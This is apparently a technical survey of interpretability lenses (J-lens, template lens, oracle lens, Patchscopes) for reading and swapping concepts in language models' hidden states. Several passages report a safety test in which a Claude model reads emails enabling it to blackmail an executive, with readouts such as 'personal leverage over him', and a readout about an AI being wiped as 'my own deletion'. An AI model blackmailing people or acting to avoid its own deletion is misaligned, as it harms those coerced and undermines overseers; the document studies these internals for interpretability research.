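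Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) found in *MicroLens* that the effect of a swap can depend on the token position. They gave Gemma-3-4B-it, the chat version of the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The J-lens shows "Texas" at "Dallas" from layer 6 and at the last token from layer 23. Swapping "Texas" for "California" at "Dallas" changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The same swap at the last token makes the model answer "California". This suggests that the direction for "California" does not simply contain "Sacramento", because it should then have pushed the model toward "Sacramento" at the last token too.

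This is also a clear case of a readable word that the model doesn't use. Across 40 pairs of US cities, the swap at the city token made the model give the new state's capital in 92% of cases, but the swap at the last token did so in at most 8%. A grid of readouts shows "Texas" at both positions and doesn't indicate that only the one at the city token matters.

Even a very successful swap does not prove that the model reasons in two steps. On similar questions about cities in other countries, the swap at the city token worked in 98% of pairs. But at the last token, the capital appeared no later than the country in 77% of the questions, as one would expect if the model had memorised a shortcut from city to capital.

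### Reasoning with a word or merely saying it

J-lens directions are defined as those that make the model more likely to say a particular word, so intervening on one might only make that word more or less likely in the output. Nanda raises this concern about experiments in which the model writes a longer text, since whether it writes a particular word can influence everything after it.

This doubt applies less when the answer is a different word from the one swapped in, or when the swap changes the text before that word. Given the first line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 completes the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already shows "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping it for "light" gives "morning light", so the intervention also changes the word before the rhyme.

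Another experiment used 63 descriptions that imply something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre. The model had to name either the country described or a different one. Ablating the direction for "France" in late layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks, as expected if the direction promotes the word. In earlier layers, the ablation had little effect when the model had to name the country described, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it had to name a different one. Ablating another country's direction had a much smaller effect. In these earlier layers, the model apparently uses its representation of France to avoid saying the word.

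### Splitting a concept found without the lens

These experiments show that J-lens directions can redirect a model, but other directions for the same concept might work as well. To find out, Anthropic's researchers obtained concept vectors without the lens, split each into the part that word directions account for and the rest, and tested each part separately.

The first part lies in what they call the J-space, the set of vectors that are sums of a few J-lens word directions with non-negative weights. They found this part with the same sparse decomposition that is used to read states, and subtracted it to get the remainder.

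The first version of the test concerned verbal report. To get a vector for a concept, the researchers recorded the model's state just before it answered "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. The J-space part, with up to 16 word directions, made up a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item, using only one part of the concept vectors and scaling all changes to the same size. The table shows how often the new item reached the model's top five outputs.

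| Direction used for the swap | Success |
|---|---|
| J-lens word direction | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

When the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values in all layers and positions, the remainder's success fell to zero. The remainder therefore seems to have had its small effect only because later layers turned it back into the word's direction.

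Some of this result is built into the method, since the J-lens selects directions for their effect on the words a model outputs. The second version is more informative because the concept and the answer are different words. For each intermediate concept in 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers averaged the model's states over other prompts with different clues to the same concept and different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all concepts. With up to 25 word directions, the J-space part typically explained 10–15% of the variance.

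Swapping the J-space parts made the model give the answer implied by the new concept in 61% of trials, about the same as the 60% for plain J-lens directions. Swapping the remainders did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the concept's J-space coordinates were fixed at their original values.

The results suggest that word directions carry most of what the model uses for these questions, even though most of the representation lies outside them. Fixing the coordinates blocks the new concept from entering the J-space, but it also keeps the original concept there at its usual strength. The 6% result is therefore evidence that the remainder rarely overrides an intact "China" or "France". This is slightly weaker than evidence that the remainder has almost no effect of its own. The boundary between the parts also depends on the decomposition, which is not unique and allows only a limited number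 of words.

### Which lens finds the more effective directions

On Anthropic's multihop prompts, ablating a word's J-lens direction changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as ablating its logit lens or tuned lens direction. In all three Claude models, swaps along J-lens directions also redirected the answer substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions.

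Zahedi and colleagues independently compared the J-lens and the logit lens on Gemma-3-4B-it. After five examples, the model had to complete a pattern, for instance by giving the capital of a country. They edited only the state at the word in question, removing the old word's component and adding twice that amount of the new word's. To find out how much any edit there could achieve, they also replaced the entire state with one from a prompt that contained the new word. The first two rows of the table show edits with both lenses' directions at the J-lens's best layer, and the other two show edits with each lens's directions at that lens's own best layer.

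| Task | J-lens swap | Logit-lens swap | Entire state replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 73% | 2% | 99% |
| Product to company | 45% | 16% | 95% |
| Word to antonym | 0% | 6% | 80% |
| English to French | 1% | 7% | 88% |

Random changes of the same size succeeded at most 1% of the time. On the two-hop questions about cities, the J-lens scored 92% and 98%, compared with 38% and 25% for the logit lens.

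The logit lens was better for making the model say a word. When Zahedi and colleagues added a word's direction to the state at the last token, the logit lens's direction worked for at least 90% of items from layers 6 to 8 onward, while the J-lens's direction reached that level only at layers 22 to 30. The logit lens's direction is the word's row of the unembedding matrix, which the output layer uses to score the word, and much of it passes through the layers unchanged. The J-lens's direction is the one that later layers usually turn into the word, including at later positions, but the last token has no later positions to influence. In the middle of the model, the two directions for a word are only weakly related, with an average cosine of 0.06 at layer 8 and 0.31 at layer 20.

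A larger experiment seems to contradict this. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that in 18 of 19 open models, adding J-lens directions halfway through the model made the chosen word score highest among 1,500 candidates for 92–100% of words. But the experiment added the direction at every position from the 16th onward, so its effects on later positions could build up. This is much closer to what the J-lens averages over than an edit to a single state is.

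The difference between the lenses also shrinks near the output. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied 25 cases in which Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model, went along with a falsehood in the prompt although the J-lens showed the true answer. Ablating the false word's J-lens direction in layers 19 to 29 of 32 restored the correct answer in 11 cases. Ablating a random direction, or the direction for an unrelated word or the true word, restored none. Taking the false word's direction from the unembedding matrix instead worked about as well, as one would expect in layers this close to the output.

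Davide and Collovà also trained a linear probe for truth that was 77% accurate, and ablating its direction restored no correct answers. They take this as proof that reading a fact from a state does not give control over it. But this ablation is not comparable to ablating the false word's direction, which makes the model less likely to repeat that word. The probe separates true statements from false ones in general, so there is no particular reason for removing its direction to make the true answer more likely.

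### What a failed swap means

A swap may fail because the model isn't using the concept, but it can also fail for several other reasons. In the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swapping "17" or "4" for another number has almost no effect on the answer. The model gets the sum right, so it must use both numbers and represent them, or the operation that combines them, in a form that these two word directions don't capture. The 48 failed swaps of number words are ambiguous in the same way.

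A swap can also fail because it is too weak. When one of Anthropic's swaps failed, the model usually kept its original answer, but the intended answer had often moved up the ranking. Doubling the strength made 25 more trials succeed. However, Nanda expects errors in J-lens directions to do more harm in interventions than in readouts, because ablating an inaccurate direction removes only part of the concept, and a stronger push amplifies the error along with the concept.

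Nanda and two collaborators saw something like this in Qwen3.6-27B. On ambiguous sentences such as puns, the J-lens showed Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean". Ablating the directions for these tokens had little effect. Subtracting the directions more strongly, across several positions, made the model recognise puns and wordplay less often, but it is hard to rule out that such a strong change simply disrupts the model.

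The effect of a change also depends on the layer. In Gemma-3-4B-it, changing the state at a word stopped working after about layer 21 in the pattern-completion tasks, because later positions had already copied the relevant information. When the task was to give the antonym of "undue", swapping in "rural" produced "urban" only at layers 18 to 20, and only at a higher strength than in the table. At layer 12, the J-lens showed formatting tokens for both words, so their directions did not yet match what the state contained. For "comfortable", the J-lens first showed the word at layer 23, too late to change the answer. Zahedi and colleagues found that words with many dictionary senses, such as "flat" with 24, ranked worse in early layers, perhaps because a direction averaged over contexts keeps only what a word does consistently.

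Replacing the entire state helps distinguish these explanations. If the answer stays the same, it probably no longer depends on anything at that layer and position. If the answer changes, as it did in 80% of the antonym pairs, the state contains something relevant that the word direction doesn't capture. At the last token of the Dallas prompt, replacing the state at layer 25 or later changed the answer, although swapping "Texas" there did not. Since "Texas" was readable there with the J-lens, the model was more likely using something else in the state, such as the capital it had already begun to retrieve.

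Some computations also don't use a readable word, so a failed swap on one task doesn't show that the word is unused in others. Many concepts have names longer than one token, and a swap along the direction for the first token may fail because that token is a poor stand-in for the whole name.

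## Giving whole words their own directions

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a Claude model reads emails that give it the means to blackmail an executive. At one middle-layer state, the J-lens's top entries are "black" and "ext", probably the first tokens of "blackmail" and "extortion". On a question whose intermediate concept is photosynthesis, the lens's closest entry is "phot". A reader who already suspects the word can complete it, but "black" could also be the colour or the start of "black hole" or "blackboard".

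### Why a readout stops at fragments

All the lenses so far score a hidden state against the rows of the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. The tokenizer splits "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" into several tokens, so neither word has its own row. A transport map doesn't help, because it carries the existing rows back to an earlier layer without adding new ones.

The pieces that a tokenizer cuts a word into often mean nothing by themselves. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The same tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four.

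The problem is worse in many other languages. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for translations of the same texts, Qwen3's tokenizer needs over four times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, and about ten times as many for Odia. When a script is poorly covered, tokenizers fall back on single bytes, and a Chinese character takes three bytes. A token readout could then show pieces of characters.

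The J-lens gets a token's direction from derivatives, so one might try the same with the probability of a whole word. For a word of two tokens, this is a product:

$$P(\text{black, mail}) = P(\text{black}) \times P(\text{mail} \mid \text{black})$$

The model computes the first factor at the current position, but computes the second only at the next position, after "black" has become part of the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives this as the reason the J-lens doesn't extend easily to longer words. A researcher could insert "black" into the text and differentiate the second factor, but would have to repeat this for every word and every context.

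### Adding up the pieces

A cheaper idea is to add the directions of a word's tokens, or to average them. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, point out that this ignores order:

$$d_{\text{black}} + d_{\text{hole}} = d_{\text{hole}} + d_{\text{black}}$$

so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector.

The average and the sum also give poor scores. If "black" scores 6 on some state, "hole" 2 and "coffee" 1, the average gives "black hole" 4, and an averaged phrase can never rank above its highest-scoring token. The sum gives "black hole" 8, but it also gives "black coffee" 7, which is more than "black" scores alone. With sums, phrases that contain one high-scoring token would crowd the top of the list.

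Gong and colleagues tested such substitutes on 500 words that are single tokens in five open models, so each word has a J-lens direction for comparison. They split every word in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and checked which of the 500 directions was closest to the substitute. The average of the two pieces picked out the right word for 23% to 67% of the words, depending on the model, and the first piece alone did so for 29% to 58%. A vector built from the model's own hidden states after it had read both pieces was right at least 98% of the time, so the model evidently processes the pieces in a way that adding them doesn't reproduce.

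### What happens to the fragments

Researchers call this process detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who proposed that a model's first layers map words split into several tokens to a representation of their meaning.

A model reads from left to right, so only the last token of a name like "Star Wars" can represent the whole name. Feucht and colleagues tested in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b whether the hidden state at "Wars" still contains "Star". For each layer, they trained linear probes on 428,000 tokens of general text. One probe predicted the current token from its hidden state, another predicted the token before it, and so on. They then tested the probes on the last tokens of names in 5,063 factual prompts that Llama-2-7b completes correctly, and on the last tokens of 80,606 multi-token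 words from Wikipedia.

At the last token of a name or word, the probes lost the ability to recover the earlier tokens, and even the current one, within roughly the first ten layers. This didn't happen at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues, who had expected "Star" to be readable at "Wars", call the loss token erasure and interpret it as a sign that the model replaces the fragments with a representation of the whole.

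They also turned the effect into a score for any sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$:

$$\psi = \frac{\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\left[\,s_{t,-1}\,\delta(t,-1) + s_{t,-2}\,\delta(t,-2)\,\right]}{2n+1}$$

Here $\delta(t,i)$ is how far the probability of the correct token at position $t+i$ drops between layers 1 and 9, according to a probe that reads the state at position $t$. The sign $s_{t,i}$ is +1 if that token belongs to the sequence and −1 if it comes before the sequence. For example, "Calgary" consists of the tokens "Cal", "g" and "ary". If "Cal" becomes unreadable at "g", the score of the full word rises and the score of the incomplete sequence "g", "ary" falls.

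On 500 Wikipedia articles, the score picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but they covered less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, it picked out about 900, and only 5% were words or names. Many of the others were longer expressions such as "gold medalists", perhaps because this model's vocabulary is four times as large and so fewer words are split into several tokens. The score is therefore a poor way to list the words a model has learned. Erasure is also indirect evidence, since a probe's failure to recover the fragments doesn't show what has replaced them.

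### An inner lexicon

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for representations of whole words, mostly in Llama-2-7B. They first tested whether the model distinguishes words from nonwords. They made the nonwords by shuffling tokens among 10,000 multi-token English words, keeping first tokens first and last tokens last. A classifier that compared the last token's hidden state with its four nearest neighbours told words from nonwords with 89% accuracy at layer 13. At the second-to-last token, where the word is still incomplete, accuracy reached only 61%.

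Next, they split single-token words into two to five random pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and applied a version of the logit lens to the last piece. They were looking for the current word rather than the next one, so they scored the hidden state against the embedding matrix instead of the unembedding matrix. The original word ranked first for over 80% of the words at layer 15, and for 93.2% in at least one layer. For words with typos, the correctly spelled word ranked first in about 40% of cases at the best layer.

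This test can't work for a word like "unhappiness", which has no row in either matrix. Kaplan and colleagues therefore used the model to decode the state. They took the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and replaced the X with the state at the word's last token. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the complete word in 64% of cases, although it received only one vector and had not been trained on such vectors as input. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with every layer's state. These words may have no unified representation, or the model may be unable to read it at the input.

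They also tested whether the MLPs help produce the word. They removed the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, which affected about 5% of the layers, and the share of split words that the lens recovered fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random outputs had almost no effect on this share. Removing the matching outputs also made the model worse at naming capitals. Given country names split into two pieces, it named the correct capital 88% of the time with all MLP outputs in place, 74% with random ones removed, and 41% with the ones that matched the country removed.

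Finally, they compared whole-word states with averaged pieces by adding multi-token words to the vocabulary of Llama-2-7B. One version took the earliest state that the model could decode as the word and mapped it into the coordinates of the two matrices to make the word's new rows. The other averaged the rows of the word's tokens. Both versions then had the same short training, which left the rest of the model unchanged. The table shows how often each version correctly predicted one of the new words.

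| Text | Averaged pieces | Whole-word state |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 12.3% | 18.0% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 11.7% | 40.2% |

In Arabic, the averaged rows also reduced accuracy over all tokens from 53.5% to 21.1%, whereas the whole-word states left it almost unchanged at 53.2%.

### How the model joins the pieces

Mehta and colleagues later repeated the decoding experiment in several languages and found that models often combine a word's tokens step by step. For example, Qwen3's tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The model could already decode "Lay" from the state at "ay" in the first layer, and the full name from the state at "la" in the fifth.

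Other parts of a model seem to use the assembled words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe attention heads that copy whole words from earlier in the text. These heads attend to the ends of multi-token words, and the model relies on the heads to translate words.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Busigin and Pinter split single-token words in two and compared the state at the second piece, near the end of Llama-2-7B, with the state the intact word produces there. The cosine similarity was 0.91 between "po" + "or" and "poor", but only 0.48 between "err" + "or" and "error". They then copied one component's output for a successfully recombined word into the run for an unsuccessful one.

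For 6,409 pairs that share the second piece, like these two, copying the second layer's attention output moved the state 53% of the way to the successful word. For pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output moved it only 1% of the way, while copying the same layer's MLP output moved it 53%. Attention therefore brings in the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the second. The same two stages appeared in all twelve models tested, though in some they spanned up to ten layers.

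Busigin and Pinter argue against Kaplan and colleagues' suggestion that this is a lookup in a stored lexicon. Their evidence is that the result changed smoothly, without a threshold, when they scaled the MLP's output up or down. This seems inconclusive, because gradually scaling a looked-up vector would also have a gradual effect. Kaplan and colleagues had in any case described the lexicon as soft, with several vectors contributing to each word.

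The model can fail to join a word's pieces, depending on where the word is split. After "ad" and "vanced", the model's predictions were close to those after the intact word "advanced" and included "technology". When the word was split into "advance" and "d" instead, the predictions included "raft", as if the final "d" had begun the word "draft". Busigin and Pinter needed an intact token for comparison, so their results cover only words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole. For words that it normally splits, like "blackmail", the evidence still comes mainly from experiments in which the model decodes its own states.

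### Building the template lens

If the model has a state for a whole word, a lens could take its direction from such states instead of from the unembedding matrix. Anthropic's researchers do this in the template lens, which they introduced together with the J-lens:

1. List the words that the lens should be able to name. Anthropic's list has about 12,700 common words.
2. For each word, have Claude write short passages that the word would naturally continue. Each passage ends just before the word and never uses it. The topic, framing and style vary.
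3. Run the model on the passages and record the hidden state at the last position of each, at every layer.
4. Average these states for each word. This gives the word's mean state at that layer, $\mu_w$.
5. Subtract the overall mean, $\mu$, which removes whatever the states have in common.
6. Multiply the difference by the regularised inverse covariance of the states.

A passage for "photosynthesis" might end with "Without light, the seedlings could no longer carry out". The model is then about to write "phot", but its state should differ from the one before "photon" because the rest of the word is different. The number of tokens in a word doesn't affect the method, since it never uses a token's row.

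The result is the word's template, which serves as its word direction at that layer:

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Dividing by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ gives more weight to differences that are large relative to the states' variance. Suppose the states have three coordinates with variances of 100, 1 and 0.0001, and a word's mean differs from the overall mean by (2, 1, 0.001). The first coordinate has the largest difference, but 2 is only a fifth of that coordinate's standard deviation. Dividing each difference by the coordinate's variance gives (0.02, 1, 10).

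Now the third coordinate dominates, although a difference of 0.001 could easily be due to chance in the choice of passages. The term $\lambda I$ prevents this by adding a small number to every variance. In their version of the template lens, Gong and colleagues set $\lambda$ to a thousandth of the average variance, which is about 0.034 here. The template then becomes (0.02, 0.97, 0.03), so the second coordinate dominates instead.

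A researcher reads a state by taking its inner product with every template for its layer and sorting the words by score. This requires no transport map or unembedding step. Swaps work as they do with J-lens directions.

### Why a template resembles a J-lens direction

The template lens uses averages where the J-lens uses derivatives. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* connects the two through Stein's lemma, which has the same form as Yan and colleagues' theorem linking the J-lens to regression. Let $x$ be a hidden state with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and let $g(x)$ be the probability that the model continues with the word $w$. If $x$ follows a Gaussian distribution and $g$ is differentiable, then

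$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)]$$

In one dimension, the proof takes a single line. The density $\varphi$ of a bell curve has the derivative $\varphi'(x) = -\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma^2}\varphi(x)$, so integration by parts gives

$$\int g'(x)\,\varphi(x)\,dx = -\int g(x)\,\varphi'(x)\,dx = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int g(x)(x-\mu)\,\varphi(x)\,dx$$

The left side of the lemma is the average effect that a small change in the state has on the word's probability. For a single-token word, this is roughly what the J-lens measures.

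The right side leads to the template. It averages the states' deviations from the mean, giving more weight to states that make the word likely. Let $p_w = \mathbb{E}[g(x)]$ be the word's overall probability. The weighted mean of the states themselves is

$$\mu_w = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g(x)\,x]}{p_w}$$

which is the average state in contexts where the word comes next. The passages are meant to supply exactly these contexts. Substituting it into the lemma gives

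$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = p_w\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu) \approx p_w\,t_w$$

Since $p_w$ is a positive number, the template and the average derivative point in nearly the same direction, differing so far only because of the small $\lambda$. The argument also holds when $w$ is more than one token, so an average that needs no derivatives can replace the derivative of a whole word's probability, which is hard to compute.

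The two assumptions that failed for Yan and colleagues' theorem also fail here. Hidden states are not Gaussian, and the probability of the next word also depends on the states at other positions. The second failure probably matters more, because a template, like a regression matrix, includes associations with the rest of the text even if changing the state would have no effect.

Even if both assumptions held, the two lenses would differ slightly. The J-lens differentiates the final hidden states at the current and later positions, whereas $g$ is a probability that concerns only what comes next. The lenses also average over different contexts. Dividing both sides by $p_w$ shows that the template is the average derivative of the word's log-probability over contexts where the word is about to appear. The J-lens averages over ordinary text, where any particular word is rarely about to appear.

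### Tests by word length

On the blackmail emails, the template lens gives "blackmail" for the same state where the J-lens gives "black" and "ext". It also ranks "photosynthesis" near the top on the question where the J-lens shows "phot".

Researchers can change the model's answer by using templates to swap one name for another in the middle layers. When asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, the model correctly answers "Russian", but it answers "German" after the researchers use the two names' templates to swap "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven". The opposite swap on a question about Beethoven changes "German" to "Russian". The J-lens has directions only for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of the two names, and swapping those produces neither change.

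Anthropic's researchers then ran two larger tests on multi-hop questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. In the first, they used 126 prompts and counted how often each lens ranked the concept in its top ten. In the second, they used 112 pairs of concepts, 53 single-token and 59 multi-token, and counted how often swapping one concept for the other produced the answer implied by the new concept.

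The J-lens did well on single-token concepts in both tests and much worse on longer ones. Averaging its scores over all of a word's tokens didn't help. The template lens performed about equally well at every length.

For single-token concepts, the two lenses perform about equally well. The template lens was slightly worse at readouts here and somewhat better at swaps, but on the 50 two-hop prompts from the J-lens's main tests, it was better at readouts and worse at swaps. With samples of about 50, a success rate of 70% is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, so these small differences may be due to chance.

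A template could score well on the readout test by detecting clues to a word in the hidden state, even if the model never combined them. A passage that leads up to "photosynthesis" will probably mention plants, light or sugar, and so will a question that hints at photosynthesis without naming it. Varying the topics of the passages should reduce this problem, but can't remove it for words that belong to one subject. The swaps partly make up for this weakness, because a swap that changes the answer is harder to explain by clue detection.

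Gong and colleagues got much weaker swaps when they rebuilt the template lens for five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They used 200 passages per word and tested the lens on 2,400 prompts whose intermediate concepts were all several tokens long. Replacing one concept's template with another's brought the new answer into the model's top ten in 7% to 28% of trials, compared with 2% to 5% for random directions. The old answer usually stayed in the top ten too, and a clean swap, in which the old answer drops out and the new one comes in, occurred in at most 10% of trials.

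These results aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because Gong and colleagues changed the state at fixed layers instead of across the whole middle band, chose the strength of the change differently and used other models. They were also testing the template lens as a baseline for their own method. Still, the success of template swaps seems to depend heavily on the model or the procedure.

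### Faults of the template lens

Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the answer in early layers and skips the intermediate concept. Some passages that lead up to "eight" may well be about spiders, so the template for "eight" can score high on a state that represents only "spider". Anthropic's researchers suspect that adding causal measurements like the J-lens's would help.

A few words also appear near the top of the readouts for many texts that have no apparent connection to them. Anthropic's researchers delete these words from the list, which works but is not a principled solution, because the lens then can't show them where they are relevant. One possible reason these words appear so often is that the passages differ from the texts people want to study. If the average state in those texts differs from the average in the passages by a vector $m$, each word gets a bonus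 of $t_w \cdot m$ regardless of the text, much like the bonus from the tuned lens's constant term.

The final layer provides a simple check, because the state there should reveal the next word. Anthropic's researchers tested this at transcript positions where the model's next word was on the list. That word appeared in the template lens's top ten only 67% of the time. The J-lens predicts the next token more reliably at this layer. Normalising the state before taking the inner products improved the template lens somewhat.

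Each word also requires a few hundred forward passes, so a list of 12,700 words takes millions. Fitting a J-lens can take millions of passes too, but gives a direction for every token at once. Gong and colleagues estimate that building their list of 38,400 words and phrases takes 20 to 30 hours on an A100 GPU, plus $1,500 to $2,000 for a language model to write the passages.

Even a list of this size leaves out most of what a researcher might want to find. It contained 25.7% of the intermediate concepts in Gong and colleagues' prompts, and a list about as long as Anthropic's would have contained 10.8%. With the longer list, the template lens ranked the right concept in its top ten for 20% to 24% of the prompts, so more than 90% of its failures involved concepts it had no template for. Including phrases would make a complete list impossible. Anthropic's 12,700 words alone form about 161 million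 ordered pairs, and each meaningful pair would need its own passages.

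## Reading phrases that were not listed in advance

A language model can write any phrase, so it is an obvious source of candidates for a lens without a fixed list. But some of its phrases may have nothing to do with the hidden state, so the method needs a way to detect them.

### Asking a model to describe the state

The simplest method has no such check. In Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, a researcher inserts a hidden state into another prompt and lets the model continue, as in the experiments that decoded whole words. SelfIE, from the same year, works similarly. Both need little preparation and can produce descriptions of any length.

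In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions reflect the inserted state. (A different Gong and colleagues rebuilt the template lens.) In their main example, the first prompt mentions a purple broccoli. They insert the state at "broccoli" in place of the x in "The color of x is green or purple?", and the model answers "green". Most text about broccoli describes it as green, and this association seems to outweigh the state's information about this particular broccoli.

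The researchers compared objects for which the model strongly prefers one color with objects for which it doesn't. Every first prompt gave the object its less usual color. Across four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Patchscopes was 18.84% less faithful on average for the objects with a strongly preferred color. For those objects, it named the color from the prompt in 23% to 48% of cases, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two options.

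The proposed remedy runs the second prompt twice, once with the inserted state and once with the ordinary word "broccoli", and amplifies the difference between the two sets of logits:

$$z = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{state}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{word}}$$

Suppose "green" leads "purple" by 3 with the ordinary word and by 1 with the inserted state. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected lead is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, so "purple" scores higher. On the color questions, the more stable version of this correction raised the success rates to between 49% and 73%.

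These tests can't fully separate a biased description from a state that contains little about the color. The unusual color was always the right answer, so any change that weakens the usual association improves the score. If the state represented "broccoli" more faintly than the word does, that would also reduce the lead of "green", and the correction could then produce "purple" even if the state contained nothing about purple. Testing the same objects in their usual colors would show how often this happens.

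### Rebuilding the state from its description

Another way to check a description is to turn it back into a vector and compare that vector with the original state. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic's researchers published in 2026, does this with two language models. One writes a description of a hidden state, and the other rebuilds the state from the description alone. The two train together, and the reward depends on how close the rebuilt state is to the original.

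The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\mu\|^2}$$

Here $\hat h$ is the rebuilt state and $\mu$ is the average state. The measure is 0 for a method that always returns the average and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* reports that Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, and gives its own measurement of 0.712 for the public versions on text not used to train them.

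A description with a high score contains a lot of information about the state, but its claims may be false. The same post points out that the reward never penalises a false claim. For example, the first model might write "a letter from a lawyer" whenever a state represents a formal complaint. The second model can learn what the phrase stands for and rebuild the state accurately, even if the original text doesn't mention a lawyer.

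A description can also be accurate about the text without revealing much about the state. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* trained a model to describe states well enough that the states could be rebuilt from the descriptions, and found the descriptions plausible but "usually guesses about the context surrounding the activation". Such a guess may correctly identify a passage about spiders, but a researcher who already has the passage learns little from it.

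### The oracle lens

The oracle lens keeps the idea of rebuilding the state but fixes the meaning of each phrase beforehand. Anthropic's researchers built it for Claude Haiku 4.5 in four stages:

1. They train a model, the reconstructor, to map a phrase to a template direction. Its training data come from the template lens. Once trained, it can also give directions for new phrases.
2. They use the reconstructor to build a large dictionary of phrases and their directions.
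3. They decompose hidden states into a few of these directions and use the matching phrases as labels. A second model, the oracle, learns to write these phrases when given the state.
4. They improve the oracle by reinforcement learning. It proposes phrases, the reconstructor turns them into directions, and the reward is the share of the state's variance that a non-negative combination of the directions explains. The reconstructor no longer changes at this stage.

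To read a state, a researcher samples several phrases from the oracle, uses the reconstructor to turn each phrase into a direction, and finds the non-negative weights on those directions that best rebuild the state. Each weight measures how much its phrase contributes to the rebuilt state.

On new transcripts, the phrases explained an average of 31% of the whitened variance at positions in the assistant's turns. Whitening rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, which keeps a few high-variance directions from dominating the measure. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that NLAs rebuild states considerably more accurately. It suggests that the oracle lens may recover only what the model could put into words, while an NLA is meant to rebuild the whole state.

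The phrases can be much more specific than single tokens. In the blackmail test, where the J-lens shows "black", a set of ten four-token phrases read from the state at an ordinary word in an email's sign-off includes "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him". For faulty code, the oracle lens gives both the bug, "delete keys while iterating", and the error it would cause, "TypeError: dictionary changed". When a user mentions taking a dangerous amount of acetaminophen, the phrases at the start of the follow-up request include "this dosage be toxic", before the model has begun to answer.

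At most positions, the phrases continue the text. Comments on the situation appear mainly at periods, line breaks and the ends of messages. At the timestamp of an email announcing that an AI system will be wiped, one readout is "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the researchers sampled continuations from Haiku at the same point, they got only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago". The oracle's reward treats all positions alike, so the researchers attribute the difference between positions to the hidden states. The first-person wording is weaker evidence about those states, because the phrases used in training came from the assistant's own outputs.

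### What a fixed reconstructor prevents

Because the reconstructor is fixed, the oracle can't develop a private code with it. If the direction for "a letter from a lawyer" doesn't match the state, the oracle gets no reward for writing that phrase, however often it does so. Anthropic's researchers therefore suspect that the oracle lens fabricates less than NLAs do, although they report no direct comparison.

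But an untrue phrase can still earn a reward if its direction happens to help reconstruct the part of the state that the other phrases miss. Suppose a whitened state is (3, 1) and the phrase "blackmail him" has the direction (1, 0). With a weight of 3, the phrase explains 90% of the state's squared length and leaves (0, 1). Adding a second phrase with the direction (0.6, 0.8) would reconstruct the state exactly, with a weight of 2.25 on the first phrase and 1.25 on the second. The reward would rise to 100% even if the second phrase had nothing to do with the situation. The oracle lens also inherits the template lens's faults, since its directions imitate templates.

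*What one activation says about a silent bug* (2026) directly measured how often a lens invents content. It applied a public oracle lens to Qwen3.6-27B as the model processed faulty code, without any question about the code. The test took ten readouts of a single state, at layer 60 and the last token of each file, and a calibrated judge decided whether they identified the bug. On 24 similar files without a bug, the false-alarm rate was 0.5%. For bugs that crash the program, the readouts identified the dangerous condition at a rate of 0.40 after subtracting the rate for the bug-free versions. For "value-class" bugs, the net rate was zero. The lens rarely invented a bug, but a readout that mentioned no bug was not evidence that the code was correct.

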